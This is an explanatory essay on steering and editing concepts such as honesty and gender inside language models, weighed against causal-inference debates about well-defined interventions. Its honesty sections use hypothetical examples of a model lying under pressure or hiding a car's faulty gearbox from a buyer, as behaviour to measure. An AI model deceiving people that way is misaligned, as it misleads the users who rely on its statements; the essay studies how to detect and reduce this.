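# What it means to intervene on a concept like honesty or gender inside a model

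## How a concept is edited inside a language model, and what makes an intervention well-defined

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and anyone with the model's files can read and overwrite these numbers while the model runs. Researchers do this to change how a model writes without retraining it. They look for a pattern in the numbers that accompanies a concept, such as honesty, a formal tone or the gender of a job applicant, and then strengthen or remove that pattern. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the first hints of this work to 2017 and 2018 in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024). Researchers now often describe their results as changes to the concept itself, such as an increase in honesty or the removal of gender.

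Reports like these amount to causal claims that changing one thing, the concept, changed the model's behaviour. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about such claims when the supposed cause is race, sex or obesity, because nobody can say what it would mean to change only that. Their argument also applies to honesty and gender inside a model. To follow it, readers need a few terms from causal inference and the arithmetic of the edits, which is short.

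### Activations and directions

The network computes in layers. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), a layer receives a list of numbers, combines it with the lists for the tokens before it, and passes a new list to the next layer. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports its results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. If the text has many tokens, researchers may use the last token's list or average the lists for all the tokens.

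One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 5,120 axes, each called a neuron. Mueller and colleagues explain that features a person could name often don't line up with single neurons and appear only as weighted mixtures of many. Such a mixture is a direction, a vector in the space of activations that researchers take to correspond to a concept. Researchers can inspect a neuron directly in the network, but they need a procedure outside the network to find a direction, and a different procedure may well produce a different one.

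The usual justification for treating a concept as a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises before criticising it. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a straight line through activation space, and moving a point along the line gives more or less of the concept. Concepts that do not logically interfere with each other can lie at right angles, so that moving along one leaves the others unchanged. The paper's counterexample is that three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so a move along one of them must shift another. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they may have to represent more concepts than that.

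The most common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes this with two sets of texts, A showing the behaviour to suppress and B showing the behaviour to elicit. The activations are averaged within each set, and the direction is mean(B) − mean(A). According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), early versions used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and later ones averaged over many examples to get a more robust vector. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs per concept. For emotion, a pair would be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They took the activation at the last word of each sentence, subtracted the sad activation from the happy one, averaged the 100 differences and scaled the result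 to length 1.

Averaging works because the subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences of a pair share, and the average tends to cancel differences that vary randomly from pair to pair. The systematic differences between the two sets remain. These include the intended concept and anything else that reliably accompanies it in those texts.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two numbers per activation instead of 5,120. Suppose the activations of formal texts average (2.5, 2.5) and those of casual texts average (−0.5, −1.5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·u, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far any activation h lies along u. It is 3.5 for the formal average and −1.5 for the casual average.

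The same dot product can serve as a simple probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. Here the probe might label a text formal whenever h·u is above 1, the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers have trained probes to detect many properties, especially grammatical ones. Mueller and colleagues classify these findings as correlational, because a probe that seems to detect one property may be responding to another that tends to occur with it. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe detects.

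### Three edits

Once a direction is known, there are three standard ways to edit an activation. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) lists them as additive steering, ablation and affine editing. For example, the activation h = (3, 1) has h·u = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so it lies towards the formal side.

| Edit | Formula | Result for h = (3, 1) | Component along u afterwards |
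|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of u (here α = 2) | h + αu | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Project u out | h − (h·u)u | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Shift to a target value (here b = 1) | h − (h·u − b)u | (2.04, −0.28) | 1 |

Each edit changes only the activation's component along u, but the edits differ in whether they preserve differences between texts. Suppose a second text has activation (1, 3), whose component along u is 3.0. Adding 2u raises both texts' components by the same amount, so the gap of 0.4 between them remains. Projecting out u, or shifting to b, gives both texts the same component, so the gap disappears. A researcher who wants more of a concept should therefore add, while one who wants to remove a difference between texts can use either of the other two edits.

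Most people use "steering" to mean adding. The researcher chooses the strength α and the layers to edit. Zeng and colleagues raised α in each setting until just past the point where the text became incoherent or the images broke down, and they steered ranges of neighbouring layers. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit at every layer and every token.

Projecting out a concept sets its component to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. In the example, the formal average is 3.5 and the casual average is −1.5, so a component of 0 is on the casual side of the midpoint, which is 1. An affine edit instead sets the component to a chosen value. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint between the two groups because, in preliminary trials, setting the race and gender components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while shifting the components to the midpoint did not.

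The name given to an edit does not always match its formula. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a direction for which human language a model writes in, and describes its ablation as projecting out the language component. Its formula, h − ((h − μ)·u)u, measures that component from the average activation μ, so the edit is affine, with b = μ·u. As a control, the paper also pushes the activations along random directions, scaled to the same length as the real edit, to check that a push of that size in an arbitrary direction would not have the same effect.

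An affine edit is also the smallest edit that sets the component along u to its target value. Changing the component from 2.6 to 1 moves the point at least 1.6 units, and exactly 1.6 only if the point moves straight along u. Zhou and colleagues apply this principle, in rescaled coordinates, to how strongly a verb is biased towards "give the child the ball" over "give the ball to the child". They gave each vector its own target value. When they reversed every verb's bias, the relation between that bias and the model's later choice of construction also reversed.

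Concept erasure means changing activations so that a given class of predictors can no longer predict the concept from them. In the toy case, the affine edit stops the probe above from detecting the concept, because every text now scores exactly 1. Other probes might still succeed, and a theorem on least-squares erasure gives the conditions under which no linear probe can.

### Potential outcomes, do, consistency and modularity

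Causal inference defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between two potential outcomes. For someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take an aspirin, these are Y(1), how the head feels in an hour with the aspirin, and Y(0), how it feels in an hour without it. Only one of them can be observed. Last week's headache, which went untreated and lasted, can't supply the missing outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the same person at two different times counts as two units, each with one outcome missing.

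Language models are free of this difficulty. For a fixed input and a fixed edit, a network's activations and outputs are deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes in writing out a small network as a causal model. A researcher can run the same text through the same model twice, with the edit and without, and see both potential outcomes. (The text a model writes may vary from run to run, because the program draws words at random, but the probabilities it draws from do not.)

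The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing it at that value. A low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. So the probability of rain given a low reading is high, while the probability of rain given do(reading = low) is whatever it was before anyone touched the needle. In general, do(X = x) sets X to x and leaves all other mechanisms as they were. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the notation to networks, where do(h := h̃) replaces the activation h with a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The paper argues that a probe that predicts a model's refusals from a layer is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but that it takes an intervention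 to show that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses.

An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as an "appropriately exogenous causal process" with no essential connection to human action. For example, if a cat knocked a barometer and changed its reading, that would count as an intervention on the reading.

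Consistency is the condition that the outcome under a treatment does not depend on how the treatment came about. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives an example in which it fails. A man called Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Weight gain of 20 kg" describes both cases, so there is no single answer to what would happen to Zeus if he gained 20 kilograms.

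An intervention is well-defined when it is specified closely enough that every way of carrying it out has the same effect on the outcome of interest. Hernán and Robins allow irrelevant details to be left out. A study of running need not say whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, since experts agree that the direction makes no difference. They concede that this judgment rests only on expert agreement, which later findings could overturn. The detail needed also depends on the outcome. How an applicant became obese may not matter to their chance of an interview if the employer sees only a résumé and a photograph, but it would matter a good deal to their risk of a heart attack.

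A causal model is modular if each of its mechanisms can be changed without changing the others. In a kitchen where a timer starts the kettle and a lever starts the toaster, for example, a cook can bypass the timer and switch the kettle on by hand without affecting how the toaster's lever works. But if the wiring is so poor that the toaster cuts out whenever the kettle is on, a model that treats the two as separate mechanisms is not modular, and its predictions about the toaster will go wrong when someone interferes with the kettle. The philosophical paper *A Theory of Structural Determination* holds that its account should guarantee modularity for any correct structural equations model, which is a causal model with an equation for each variable it explains.

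### What an edit is aimed at

The terms "gender direction" and "honesty direction" do not specify what "gender" or "honesty" refers to. There are at least three possibilities, and they require different tests.

An edit may target an attribute of a person described in the input. Karvonen and Marks compute directions for race and gender from texts about people of different groups. While the model screens résumés, they shift its activations along both directions to the midpoint between the groups, aiming to stop race and gender from influencing its recommendations. The edit acts on what the model has computed about an applicant from names, pronouns and other cues.

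Experiments on human employers have the same limitation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* discusses one by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. The experimenters could manipulate the race an employer would perceive, and critics may object that the effect of perceived race can differ from the effect of race itself.

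Other edits target a property of the text the model produces. Zeng and colleagues built a formality direction from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", and used it to make a model's e-mails more and more colloquial. Readers can see the change in the e-mails, but the boundaries of the concept are still not obvious. When the researchers applied the same direction, found only from wording, while a model generated images, the formality of the clothes in the pictures changed too. That could be a side effect, or a sign that the model's representation of formality is broader than the pairs used to find it.

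Honesty, finally, is a disposition of the model itself. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) distinguishes it from accuracy. A model is dishonest when it states a falsehood even though it would give the right answer if asked neutrally, whereas a model that states a falsehood because it has the facts wrong is only inaccurate. The paper scores honesty with MASK, a benchmark that first elicits the model's belief under neutral conditions and then compares it with what the model asserts under pressure to say something false. Judging whether a model is honest therefore requires comparing its outputs in different circumstances, and a disposition should also hold in circumstances that nobody has tried yet.

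An edit meant to change one thing can easily change another instead. For example, making a model's prose sound candid changes a property of the text, but may not affect honesty. Similarly, if an edit removes "he" and "she" from a model's assessment of an applicant, the applicant's gender could still influence the verdict just as much.

### The numbers and the concept

As an intervention on numbers, an edit is extremely well-defined, and it has several advantages that epidemiologists studying body weight lack. The instruction "replace (3, 1) with (2.04, −0.28) at layer 20, at this token" can be carried out in only one way. Consistency holds because the later computation receives the new numbers and no record of how they were produced. Modularity holds because overwriting an activation doesn't change the weights of any other layer. The researcher can also observe both potential outcomes by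 running the model with and without the edit.

But the reports describe interventions on honesty and gender, and these are less well-defined. Suppose a second researcher collects different formal and casual texts and gets the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Adding two units of it to (3, 1) gives (4.6, 2.2), where the first researcher got (4.2, 2.6). Each has raised formality by two units on their own measure, but the model may respond differently to the two edits. This is the same problem as with Zeus's 20 kilograms. Real directions vary even when the texts stay the same, because the procedure also varies. Góral and colleagues, for example, use the line along which the differences between honest and dishonest prompts vary most (their first principal component), rather than the average of those differences.

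Joshi and colleagues describe the gap in terms of evidence. If a model's behaviour changes steadily as α increases, the experiment shows that the direction is a "control handle". The claim that the model represents honesty along that direction is stronger, because it requires the direction to correspond to a variable that the model's own computation uses. A direction could work as a handle while mixing several concepts, being one of many that work equally well, or exploiting a shortcut the model does not normally take. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

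A researcher can set every activation in a model to an exact value, but it is an open question whether doing so sets a concept like honesty or gender. More measurement alone may not settle this, because people disagree about what would count as intervening on such a concept.

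## The view that an effect needs a stated way of bringing the cause about

Some researchers hold that a causal claim has a definite meaning only when someone can say what would bring the cause about. If two ways of bringing it about lead to different results, they ask for two separate claims. Statisticians reached this position by thinking about experiments, and epidemiologists by thinking about body weight. On this view, researchers can report the effect of adding a particular vector to a language model, but not yet the effect of increasing the model's honesty.

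### Treatments and attributes

Near the end of *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland states the motto "no causation without manipulation," which he made up with the statistician Donald Rubin. *Causes*, an online methods text, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Rubin. Under Holland's rule, something can be a cause only if it could "in principle" be a treatment in an experiment. An experiment that is too expensive or too cruel to run can still give a causal claim its meaning, provided that someone can describe it.

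Holland compares three explanations of why a woman did well on an exam. The first is that her teacher coached her, which means she would have done worse without the coaching. The second is that she is a woman. Holland finds no such comparison here, because no experimenter could expose one person to being a woman or, alternatively, to being a man. This explanation can only mean that women do better than men on this exam. The third is that she studied, and Holland is unsure about it. A teacher could stop her from studying, but that would be something done to her, like the coaching. Counting the hours she studied would measure her studying, but it isn't a way to make anyone study.

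Let Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) be the potential outcomes for a person u under a treatment t and a control c. Both have a meaning because u could have received either. An attribute, however, has only one value for each person. Holland argues that if u is a woman, there is no outcome for u as a man, and so no difference to compute.

The notation alone does not separate treatments from attributes such as sex or race. A person has only one treatment, just as they have only one sex or race, yet Holland still allows an outcome for a treated person had they gone untreated. The distinction rests on the premise that an untreated person would still be the same person, while a person with a different sex or race would not. Anyone who rejects that premise can write down both outcomes for an attribute too. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong reads Holland in a way that depends less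 on personal identity. On this reading, a treatment is something one can define and change independently of the person who gets it, whereas changing an attribute means changing other characteristics along with it.

Holland applies the rule strictly. He objects even to the hypothesis that pupils' achievement affects their choice of secondary school, because he can't see how achievement could be a treatment. Smoking was a harder case in the 1950s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that it might only be a sign of genetic differences that also led to lung cancer. Others answered that cancer rates rose with the amount smoked and were lower among people who quit than among those who continued. Holland takes these answers as attempts to show that smoking is something people can do more or less of, and can give up.

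### Too many ways to change a body weight

Obesity raises a different difficulty than sex does. People can gain or lose weight and remain the same people, but, as with Zeus's 20 kilograms, their weight can change in too many ways.

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. These studies compare people by body mass index, or BMI (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Hernán and Taubman argue that the studies violate consistency because they never specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. They call the outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 "too vague a concept", in a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. In their view, a randomised trial avoids this problem because its organisers have to decide what the participants will do.

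This view is now standard teaching. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* tells researchers to state a well-defined treatment before choosing a statistical method. Its example of a vague treatment is weight loss, which depression, cancer and amputation can all cause. A stated daily amount of vigorous exercise is a clearer treatment.

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán denies that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is a good scientific question. His 2016 paper *Does Water Kill?* illustrates the problem by asking whether drinking fresh water kills, a question too vague to answer. Hernán narrows it to a swig of fresh water, and then to a swig from the Broad Street pump in London, which the physician John Snow linked to a cholera outbreak in 1854. Each added detail excludes some ways of drinking water that would have had different outcomes. Hernán advises adding details "until no meaningful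 vagueness remains".

### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines show how a variable can be measurable and still have no single effect. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main parts. In their example, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) protects against it. A diet can change the total only by changing these parts, which determine the total by definition.

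In an invented example, a patient's risk score is 0.2·LDL − 0.3·HDL, and two diets both cut total cholesterol from 200 to 170.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15 |
| Diet A | 120 | 50 | 170 | 9 |
| Diet B | 140 | 30 | 170 | 19 |

Diet A lowers the risk by 6 and diet B raises it by 4, although both lower total cholesterol by 30. Since LDL is the total minus HDL, the score is 0.2·(total − HDL) − 0.3·HDL, or 0.2·total − 0.5·HDL. Setting the total to 170 fixes the first term at 34, but the second can still vary with HDL, so the two diets can have different effects on risk.

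A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Suppose its organisers aim for a total of 170 and let each clinic pick the diet. The trial shows a benefit, with an average score of 11, if four-fifths of the patients end up on diet A, but harm, with an average of 17, if four-fifths end up on diet B. Both trials could be otherwise flawless. Spirtes and Scheines think that hidden structure of this kind may explain why some experiments fail to replicate, in medicine and other fields.

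In their own example, HDL and LDL can each be high or low, so a medium total cholesterol can mean high HDL with low LDL or the reverse. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and about 0.48 in the population as a whole. A researcher asked for the effect of setting the total to medium could give the whole range, average over the possibilities using prior probabilities, or reply "can't tell". A trial gives a single figure without a warning, which is misleading.

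The effect of changing a summed variable doesn't always depend on how it is changed. If HDL raised the invented score as much as LDL, the formula would be 0.2·total, and both diets would lower the score from 40 to 34. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate, and they note that a variable can have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. In their version of this case, heart disease depends only on the total, but another disease depends on HDL alone, so the probability of that disease still varies with the diet.

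Under Dong's definition, an intervention on X is well-defined for a given study if X has a sufficiently determinate effect on the outcome of interest and the researchers can identify that effect from the intervention reasonably unambiguously. This makes "is X a cause?" a poor question, and Dong would rather ask whether to use X as a cause in a particular kind of study.

### Steering as a treatment

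Steering fits Holland's scheme well if we describe it by what the researcher does. The unit can be one run of a model on one prompt, and the treatment is something like "add this list of 5,120 numbers, multiplied by 4, to the activations at layer 20, at every token". Holland also insists that an effect is relative to some other treatment, so the report has to name that other treatment. The effect relative to an unedited model may differ from the effect relative to a model that received a random vector of the same length.

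"Increase honesty" is more like "lower total cholesterol". Imagine a probe for honesty that responds to the sum of two things in the model's activations: firmness (how strongly the model holds to the answer it would give if asked neutrally) and frankness of tone. Both start at 1, so the probe reads 2. One vector raises firmness to 3, another raises frankness to 3, and either way the probe reads 4. Under pressure to lie, the firmer model might keep telling the truth, while the franker one might lie in a more candid tone. A researcher who had found only one of these vectors would see a clear difference from the unedited model, but the data wouldn't show that another vector with the same probe reading would have had a different effect.

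The probe has the same weakness as the count of study hours in Holland's example. It gives a score for honesty, and a researcher can raise that score, but neither fact makes honesty a treatment.

Researchers can rerun the same model on the same prompts with a different vector. If several vectors, found from different texts or by different procedures, all raise the honesty score, researchers can check whether they also have the same effect on the outcome of interest. If the effects differ, they can report the range, which is the most informative of the answers that Spirtes and Scheines allow. They would need to check each outcome separately, because the vectors might have the same effect on how often a model lies but quite different effects on how often it refuses to answer.

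Gender in a résumé is less straightforward because, although the edit to the model is a treatment, the applicant's gender is an attribute on Holland's account. Perceived gender therefore has to stand in for it, as perceived race did in the experiment on employers.

### Defining the variable by hand

By 2026 this line of thought had reached interpretability research, in the argument that causal inference starts only after somebody has chosen the variables, and that its formulas can't be used to check that choice. The argument draws on Hernán and on the statistician David Freedman, who in 1991 held up John Snow as an example to other statisticians. Snow went door to door to learn which company supplied each household's water, and Freedman thought statistical technique couldn't replace this kind of legwork.

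In studying a language model, the legwork would mostly be reading. A researcher would describe what counts as honest in ordinary words, have a language model label texts by that description, and have people check a sample of the labels. The researcher would then publish the description and the results of the checks, on the view that other people need these more than they need the code. Someone who disagreed with the description could read a hundred examples and propose better wording.

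The wording of a definition can determine whether a model counts as honest. Suppose a model is helping to sell a car with a faulty gearbox and doesn't mention the fault. The model has been honest if honesty means never asserting what one would deny under neutral questioning, but not if honesty includes volunteering what the buyer needs to know. Two papers could both correctly report a rise in "honesty" and be describing different things.

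Published labels would expose such differences and would take little work compared with the experiments. But they establish what a score measures, which is only part of what Hernán asks for. A laboratory can measure total cholesterol exactly, and diets A and B will still change the risk in opposite directions. Similarly, two vectors could produce the same increase in a carefully checked honesty score and differ in everything else they do, so the researcher has to specify the edit as well as the label.

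Joshi and colleagues leave more to theory, holding that causal inference itself specifies what makes a mapping from activations to high-level structures valid, and what data or assumptions a researcher needs to establish one. The two positions conflict less than they might appear to. A theory can give the conditions under which some variable in a network behaves as a single cause, but whether that variable should be called "honesty" depends on how people use the word, and someone has to look at examples to find out.

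### How much to specify

The main objection to this approach is that it rules out useful causal claims. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) criticize what they call the restricted potential outcomes approach, on which epidemiologists should consider only causes that correspond to well-specified interventions. They point out that heat waves cause deaths and mutations cause drug resistance, whether or not anyone can intervene on either. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it.

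The cholesterol case poses a problem for both sides. Total cholesterol is the textbook example of an ambiguous cause, yet the rough claim about it was still useful because it helped researchers decide where to look. Similarly, finding that an "honesty direction" changes a model's answers could be valuable even if the direction later turns out to mix several things.

Part of this complaint rests on a disputed reading. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary by Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, says that most people in the field want a specific description of an intervention, whether or not humans can currently carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to*, a letter from other critics, answer that they never called feasibility a logical part of the approach, but that its teachers choose examples as if it were.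 They add that nobody has made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well-defined. Judea Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, rejects the demand more thoroughly and treats manipulation as merely a convenient way to learn about causes that exist without it.

Feasibility is hardly an issue for language models, because researchers can carry out any edit they can write down. The complaint about states applies better to these models. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if obesity and high blood pressure no longer count as causes, epidemiologists will study only interventions and overlook what makes people ill. In *Educational note*, Pearce and Vandenbroucke therefore separate causes that are events from causes that are states, and states that people can modify from those they can't. An honest disposition would be a state, while adding a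 vector is an event. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know about the state, including what the model will do when nobody is steering it.

A deeper objection is that no specification is ever complete. Hernán gives an hour of exercise a day as one example of a well-specified intervention. Vandenbroucke and colleagues doubt that it is well specified, because different kinds of exercise may well affect weight and mortality differently. Even if the kind of exercise is specified, its intensity may matter, or something no one has thought of, as no one had once thought of separating LDL from HDL cholesterol. Researchers have to use background knowledge and common sense to decide which details to ignore, just as they would to interpret a claim about obesity.

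Hernán replies with the stopping rule from the water example, which is to add detail until the remaining vagueness no longer matters to the outcome. This seems a fair answer, though it makes the difference between well-defined and ill-defined interventions one of degree. That difference can still be large, since "an hour of exercise a day" leaves open whether someone swims or runs, while "a BMI of 20" leaves open whether the cause is marathon training or terminal cancer.

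Some philosophical critics object instead to the idea that a causal claim needs a precise definition to mean anything. People often talk successfully about things they can't yet define. Snow correctly blamed the water for cholera decades before Robert Koch's work on the bacterium. Perhaps "honesty" already picks out something real in a model, which researchers will learn to describe later. But that would not be enough to give honesty a determinate effect, just as "total cholesterol" picks out a real quantity and the two diets still have different effects.

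In a network, a researcher can end the regress of ever finer detail by writing down every number in the edit, but the claim then covers very little. A vector of 5,120 numbers taken from one model can't be added to the activations of a model whose layers have a different width, and where the widths do match, the same numbers may do something unrelated. People who read that steering increases honesty want to know whether it will work with other texts and other models, and they can't learn that from the fully specified claim.

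A moderately broad claim could cover a stated family of edits, such as every direction computed by averaging over pairs of honest and dishonest texts of a certain kind, applied anywhere in the middle third of the layers. By Hernán's rule, such a family is narrow enough if the differences within it don't matter. Epidemiologists can agree without an experiment that it makes no difference whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park. Interpretability researchers don't have such shared knowledge about layers, prompts or ways of computing a direction, so they would have to compare the variants before leaving those details out of the claim.

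## The view that an ideal intervention needs no stated method

Judea Pearl agrees with Hernán that dieting and exercising can affect mortality differently even when they lead to the same body weight, but he denies that this leaves the effect of obesity undefined. He separates the question of what obesity does to a body from the question of what people can do about it. If the same holds for language models, honesty could have a definite effect on a model's behaviour before anyone had settled on a way of changing it. It would still be difficult to say what counts as changing honesty and how anyone could check.

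### A change to obesity and nothing else

Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) treats do(obesity = x) as the smallest change that would make obesity equal x. This change bypasses diet and exercise and leaves intact every process that responds to obesity. Nobody can do this to a person, so Pearl imagines nature doing it, for instance by raising the fat content of one muscle by 1 per cent and letting the organs respond as they always have. In this framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is therefore a cause, because hormone levels and height respond to it, although Holland's rule excludes it.

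Pearl's best example is gas pressure. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing V, n or T, yet people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects a bumpy ride. A driver can reach the same pressure by pumping in air or by warming the air inside, and the ride should feel much the same. But in the invented example of the two diets, the effect of total cholesterol on the arteries depends on how it is changed. Someone would have to find out which case obesity resembles.

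As a second example, suppose a government can restrict cigarette advertising but can't directly stop anyone from smoking. Researchers who run experiments on advertising will still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because that effect is a stable biological fact, whereas people's susceptibility to advertisements varies between cultures. Knowing the effect also helps in assessing policies that nobody has tried. If smoking had no effect on cancer, higher cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer by making people smoke less.

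Hernán and Taubman treat consistency as a condition that a study can violate, while Pearl calls it a theorem. If mortality is Y = f(X, U), where X is obesity and U is everything else that affects mortality, then the outcome under do(X = x) is f(x, U). Someone who already has X = x also has the outcome f(x, U), so the two outcomes are equal however X came to be x. Pearl attributes any side effects to the instrument that brought about X = x, and thinks that apparent violations arise when people confuse that instrument with the state itself.

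The proof is sound, but it assumes that somebody has already written down a model. If a modeller describes the invented risk score using total cholesterol and HDL, lowering the total by 30 with HDL fixed lowers the risk by 6, as diet A did. If the modeller uses the total and LDL instead, the same score becomes 0.5·LDL − 0.3·total, and the same reduction with LDL fixed raises the risk by 9. Consistency holds in both models, even though they give opposite results for whether lowering the total is good for you. The economist Guido Imbens makes a related complaint in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), where he says Pearl's approach can answer causal questions "if you tell me how the world works". Whether that is enough depends on how much someone is willing to assume.

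### Conditions on an ideal intervention

The philosopher James Woodward spelled out what an ideal intervention requires in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y, it has to meet four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I takes over control of X, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. I is statistically independent of other causes of Y that bypass X.

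None of these conditions mentions a person or a procedure. When the intervention is an edit inside a model and X is the concept, some conditions are harder to meet than others. An affine edit sets the component along a direction, whereas adding a vector leaves that component varying with the text. The fourth condition is easy to meet, because a researcher can apply the same edit whatever the prompt. The third is hard, because the vector may encode much else besides the concept. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target.

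The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gives a definition closer to Hernán's concerns in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. A hypothetical intervention is well-defined if the state X = x, together with the rest of the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails a single outcome (or a single distribution of outcomes) for each individual. It is easy to imagine one gene variant differing while everything else stays the same, even if no one can yet alter that gene. It is harder to imagine this for a town's temperature. For it to be 40 degrees instead of 30, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might also have to differ, and they could do so in several ways. Pearl replies that the do-operator holds all of those fixed and changes only the temperature.

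VanderWeele also points out that an intervention can be ambiguous even when it is a human action. "Take pill A" is ambiguous if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening. A coarser outcome can remove an ambiguity. If the outcome is only whether blood pressure is below 130, two versions of a treatment can lead to different blood pressures but the same outcome.

In a language model, the weights, the prompt and the other activations correspond to the state of the universe, and the network's arithmetic corresponds to the laws of nature. "The model's honesty is high" passes VanderWeele's test only if every set of activations that counts as high honesty gives the same result for the outcome of interest.

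### Methods that have to agree

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argues that an effect can be tested even if nobody can produce it directly, because it constrains the effects that people can produce. Suppose a new diet I affects life expectancy Y only through cholesterol X. If one unit of I changes X by a, and one unit of X changes Y by b, then one unit of I changes Y by ab. Nobody can set X directly, but if b is zero, the diet will not work. If some diet changes Y by more than its effect on X can explain, the excess comes from side effects.

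*Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (Etievant and Viallon, 2019) works this out for obesity at age 20 and cancer by age 50. If the causes of obesity, U, affect cancer only through obesity, cancer is f(X, ξ), where X is obesity and ξ stands for cancer's other causes. Any change to U that makes X equal x₀ gives f(x₀, ξ), the same outcome as do(X = x₀). If some causes of obesity, W, also affect cancer directly, as exercise may, the outcome is f(x₀, w, ξ), which depends on w. Two exercise programmes could then produce equally lean people with different cancer risks.

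If the model is linear, with cancer risk equal to αW + βX + ξ, a trial that changes W measures a mixture of the two terms, and only the β part is the effect of obesity. Etievant and Viallon think that most modifiable causes of obesity are like W. A trial of exercise would then measure the effect of exercise, as Hernán says, but obesity would still have an effect of its own.

This gives interpretability researchers a test that goes beyond comparing vectors. They can push a model towards a concept by prompting, steering or fine-tuning it (training it further so that its weights change). If the concept is a single variable and each method acts only through it, all three methods should have the same effect on later behaviour once they have brought the variable to the same level.

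Suppose a probe for honesty reads 2, and a prompt, an added vector and fine-tuning each raise it to 4. Under pressure to lie, the model lies half the time with no intervention, 30 per cent of the time with the prompt or the vector, and 15 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed something else as well, or the probe reading may combine several variables. A researcher could investigate by running the fine-tuned model with an affine edit that holds the probe reading at 2. If the model still lies less than it originally did, part of the improvement came from a change that the probe doesn't measure.

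Agreement between methods would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because the methods can share a side effect. For example, prompting a model to be honest could also make it more cautious, and so could adding a vector computed from such prompts.

### Do prompting and steering agree?

Theory gives some reason to expect them to. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and steering vectors as two ways of shifting a model's belief in the same hidden concept. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a narrower result about a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. An extra prompt token adds an item to the average, while steering an existing token changes that token's weight and content. Under a stated condition, some steering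 vector makes the head's output exactly what the extra token would have made it.

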